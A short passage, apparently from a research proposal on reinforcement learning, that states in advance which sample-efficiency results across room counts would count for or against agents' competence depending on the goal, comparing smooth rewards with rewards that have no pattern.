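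If this multiple keeps growing with the number of rooms, while the same agents master the smooth maps and larger networks don't close the gap, that would be evidence against goal-agnostic competence. Poor exploration wouldn't explain the result, because the agents would have visited the rooms many times and a correct first step earns a reward immediately. Nor would the goal being intractable, since a simple table can learn it.

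If the multiple stays below about three at every size for both algorithms, that would count against the view that competence depends on the goal. Deep agents would then be learning a reward with no pattern almost as efficiently as any method could, and the advantage of a smooth reward would come from letting them guess about rooms they had never visited.
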